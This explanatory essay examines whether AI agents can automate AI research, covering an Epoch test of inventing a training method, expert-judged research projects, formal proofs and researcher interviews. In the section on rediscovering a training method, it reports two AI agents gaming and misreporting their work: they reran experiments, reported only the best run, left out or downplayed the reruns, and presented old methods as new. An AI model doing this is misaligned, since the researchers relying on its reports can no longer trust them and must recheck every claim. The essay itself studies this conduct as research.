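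The record shows how fast the models improved but not who or what improved them. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that ordinary human research could explain most of the change. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could have applied all that research, and the compute it had built up in the meantime, within a few months. gw presents this as the explanation that alternatives have to improve on, but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

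OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also seems to place most of AI's contribution in the future. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. That would be an odd forecast if such a burst had already caused the change in February.

Loss doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

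OpenAI's loss has begun to fall faster than its earlier trend, while two broader capability indices have stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. Until someone tests it, the faster fall in loss is good evidence of better text prediction and weaker evidence of a matching jump in ability.

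### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI tested the research process more directly with an evaluation in which AI agents had to invent a new post-training method and beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

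Two newer models probably had seen the paper during training, and in a separate run Fable 5 received its text:

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorized | Best score, from a partial reimplementation, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorized | Tried SDPO, then gave it up after negative experiments |
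| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper | Below SDPO |

Owen and Bye put Sol's result at 15%. They compared scores after similar amounts of training time, because Sol's method made training much slower, and counted only the gain achieved within the task's rules. Without these adjustments, a generous reading would give 35%.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best one. If a method has no effect and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. Running the best one again would usually expose the mistake. The transcripts show that both models understood the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented existing or ineffective methods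 as new.

The models without the paper failed most clearly at producing a good idea. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from methods already available to it, and Fable 5's mechanism did almost nothing. The models recognized that the inflated scores were misleading, so poor judgment doesn't explain them. For a lab, though, the effect is similar to that of poor judgment, because people have to check every claim before using it.

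In the runs with knowledge of SDPO, Fable 5.1 started with a method that works and abandoned it. It may have misread its experiments, or it may have implemented the method incorrectly, so that the experiments showed its version failing. The final score would not distinguish between the two. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

Having an automatic score was clearly not enough in this evaluation. The score was noisy, and each measurement took an expensive training run. The comparison is also demanding because SDPO is a published success, and many human teams with the same budget would probably have found nothing as good. Human researchers working on the same task would provide a fairer baseline. The results also concern only one invention, so they give little idea of how often agents would succeed at others.

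### Research that experts had to judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects and asked the projects' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' authors rejected both results.

Writing code was therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. It remains unclear whether the agents lacked good ideas, chose badly among them or drew the wrong conclusions from sound experiments, because any of these could lead an expert to reject a paper. Two projects are also too few to estimate a success rate. An expert who has already answered a question may judge a different approach to it strictly, but is also well placed to notice a real flaw.

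An earlier test gives more specific evidence of weak judgment. According to METR's online summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, the model rediscovered four of five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two of five for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, implement and test the same insights. But the model was a poor judge of which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

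Mythos Preview therefore came up with most of the right ideas but had trouble evaluating them, while Sol and Fable 5 never found a good idea to evaluate. The tasks may explain the difference. Rediscovering insights within an existing project is probably easier than inventing a method from scratch, because the project limits what is worth trying. These few results don't show that generation is always what fails, or that verification is.

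### Mathematics with a proof checker

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's report *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

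Projects of this size would be very hard without a reliable checker. If a proof has 10,000 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is less than one in 20,000. A proof checker catches a bad step when an agent submits it, so the agent can try again before others build on it. It also lets agents divide the work without having to trust each other. A training experiment helps much less, since a disappointing score doesn't show which part of the idea or the code was at fault.

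But these agents also had a solution to work from, which Sol and Fable 5 lacked. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had to fill in and repair known arguments in a formal language, not discover the main ideas. AI has also proved new theorems, so it doesn't always need a known proof to succeed in mathematics. But formalizing a known proof is still a poor match for inventing a training method. Epoch's runs with the SDPO paper are a closer comparison to these two projects, because those agents also had a known solution. They had no proof checker and fell short, which fits the verification argument.

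Even in that comparison, several things differ. Checking a proof takes far less compute than a training experiment, the result doesn't vary at random, and developers can generate almost unlimited practice by using the checker as a reward. The mathematics projects also used large teams of agents and newer models. Together, the cases show that AI can complete enormous projects when checking takes little compute and is nearly perfect, but not how much of that success would remain if agents had the same training, plan and budget without a checker.

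People also chose both theorems, so neither project tested whether AI can decide which mathematics is worth doing.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what could limit that automation, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks were.

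Researchers cited compute as a constraint in 11 interviews, more than any other, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Many said AI lacked creativity. Only two said the difficulty was validation, arguing that AI can easily generate ideas but struggles to tell good ones from bad.

None of the planned questions asked directly about the verification argument, so two out of 25 is not evidence against it. Other answers come close to it. A researcher at a leading AI company said that a threshold for self-improvement was whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, and that beyond it human time would stop being a major constraint. A doctoral student thought that ideas that change a whole field are especially hard to evaluate in advance, even for experts with decades of experience.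 Another researcher said that progress on a benchmark for judging research ideas would make an intelligence explosion look closer if it carried over to new areas.

Some of the researchers who mentioned compute may also have been thinking of verification, since experiments use compute to test ideas. Others may have meant the compute needed to train larger models, and the published counts don't separate the two.

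People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but they also have commercial reasons for optimism, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. The sample wasn't random, and about one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to be interviewed. The interviews predate all the models in the tests above, so they are better evidence of which bottlenecks researchers had in mind than of which ones remain.

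### Does progress follow checkability?

AI does best where checking is easy and reliable, and its research becomes less dependable where results are noisy or an expert has to assess them. This broad pattern is consistent with the generation–verification gap, but at least four other explanations predict much the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that researchers can report gains only where they can measure them, as with Chen and colleagues' survey. This applies to both AECI and loss. It could explain why gains on open-ended projects go unreported, but not why experts rejected the results of those projects.

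The effect of practice during training is harder to rule out. Developers train models heavily on problems with automatic checks, so a model may be better at these problems even when it has no checker to consult. In that case, verification would have produced the skill during training but would not limit the research itself. Giving the same trained agents a proof project with and without access to the checker could separate the two effects. A large drop in quality without the checker would show that the agents rely heavily on checking while they work.

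Known solutions and the time and compute needed for feedback explain part of the difference between the mathematics projects and Epoch's test. An agent that gets feedback in seconds can make thousands of attempts, but it can make far fewer when its experiments draw on a limited number of GPU-hours. This limit would slow an agent even if every experiment gave an accurate result. Experiments that used less compute would allow more attempts, but they wouldn't correct a judge that is consistently wrong.

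An extension of Epoch's test could show which part of research the agents fail at. One group of agents would implement a good idea they were given, as in the runs with the SDPO paper. Another would rank a list of ideas that included SDPO before running anything, and a third would interpret a finished set of experiments. An agent that ranks SDPO highly but never invents it has trouble producing ideas, while one that produces similar ideas and discards them despite a correct implementation has trouble judging them.
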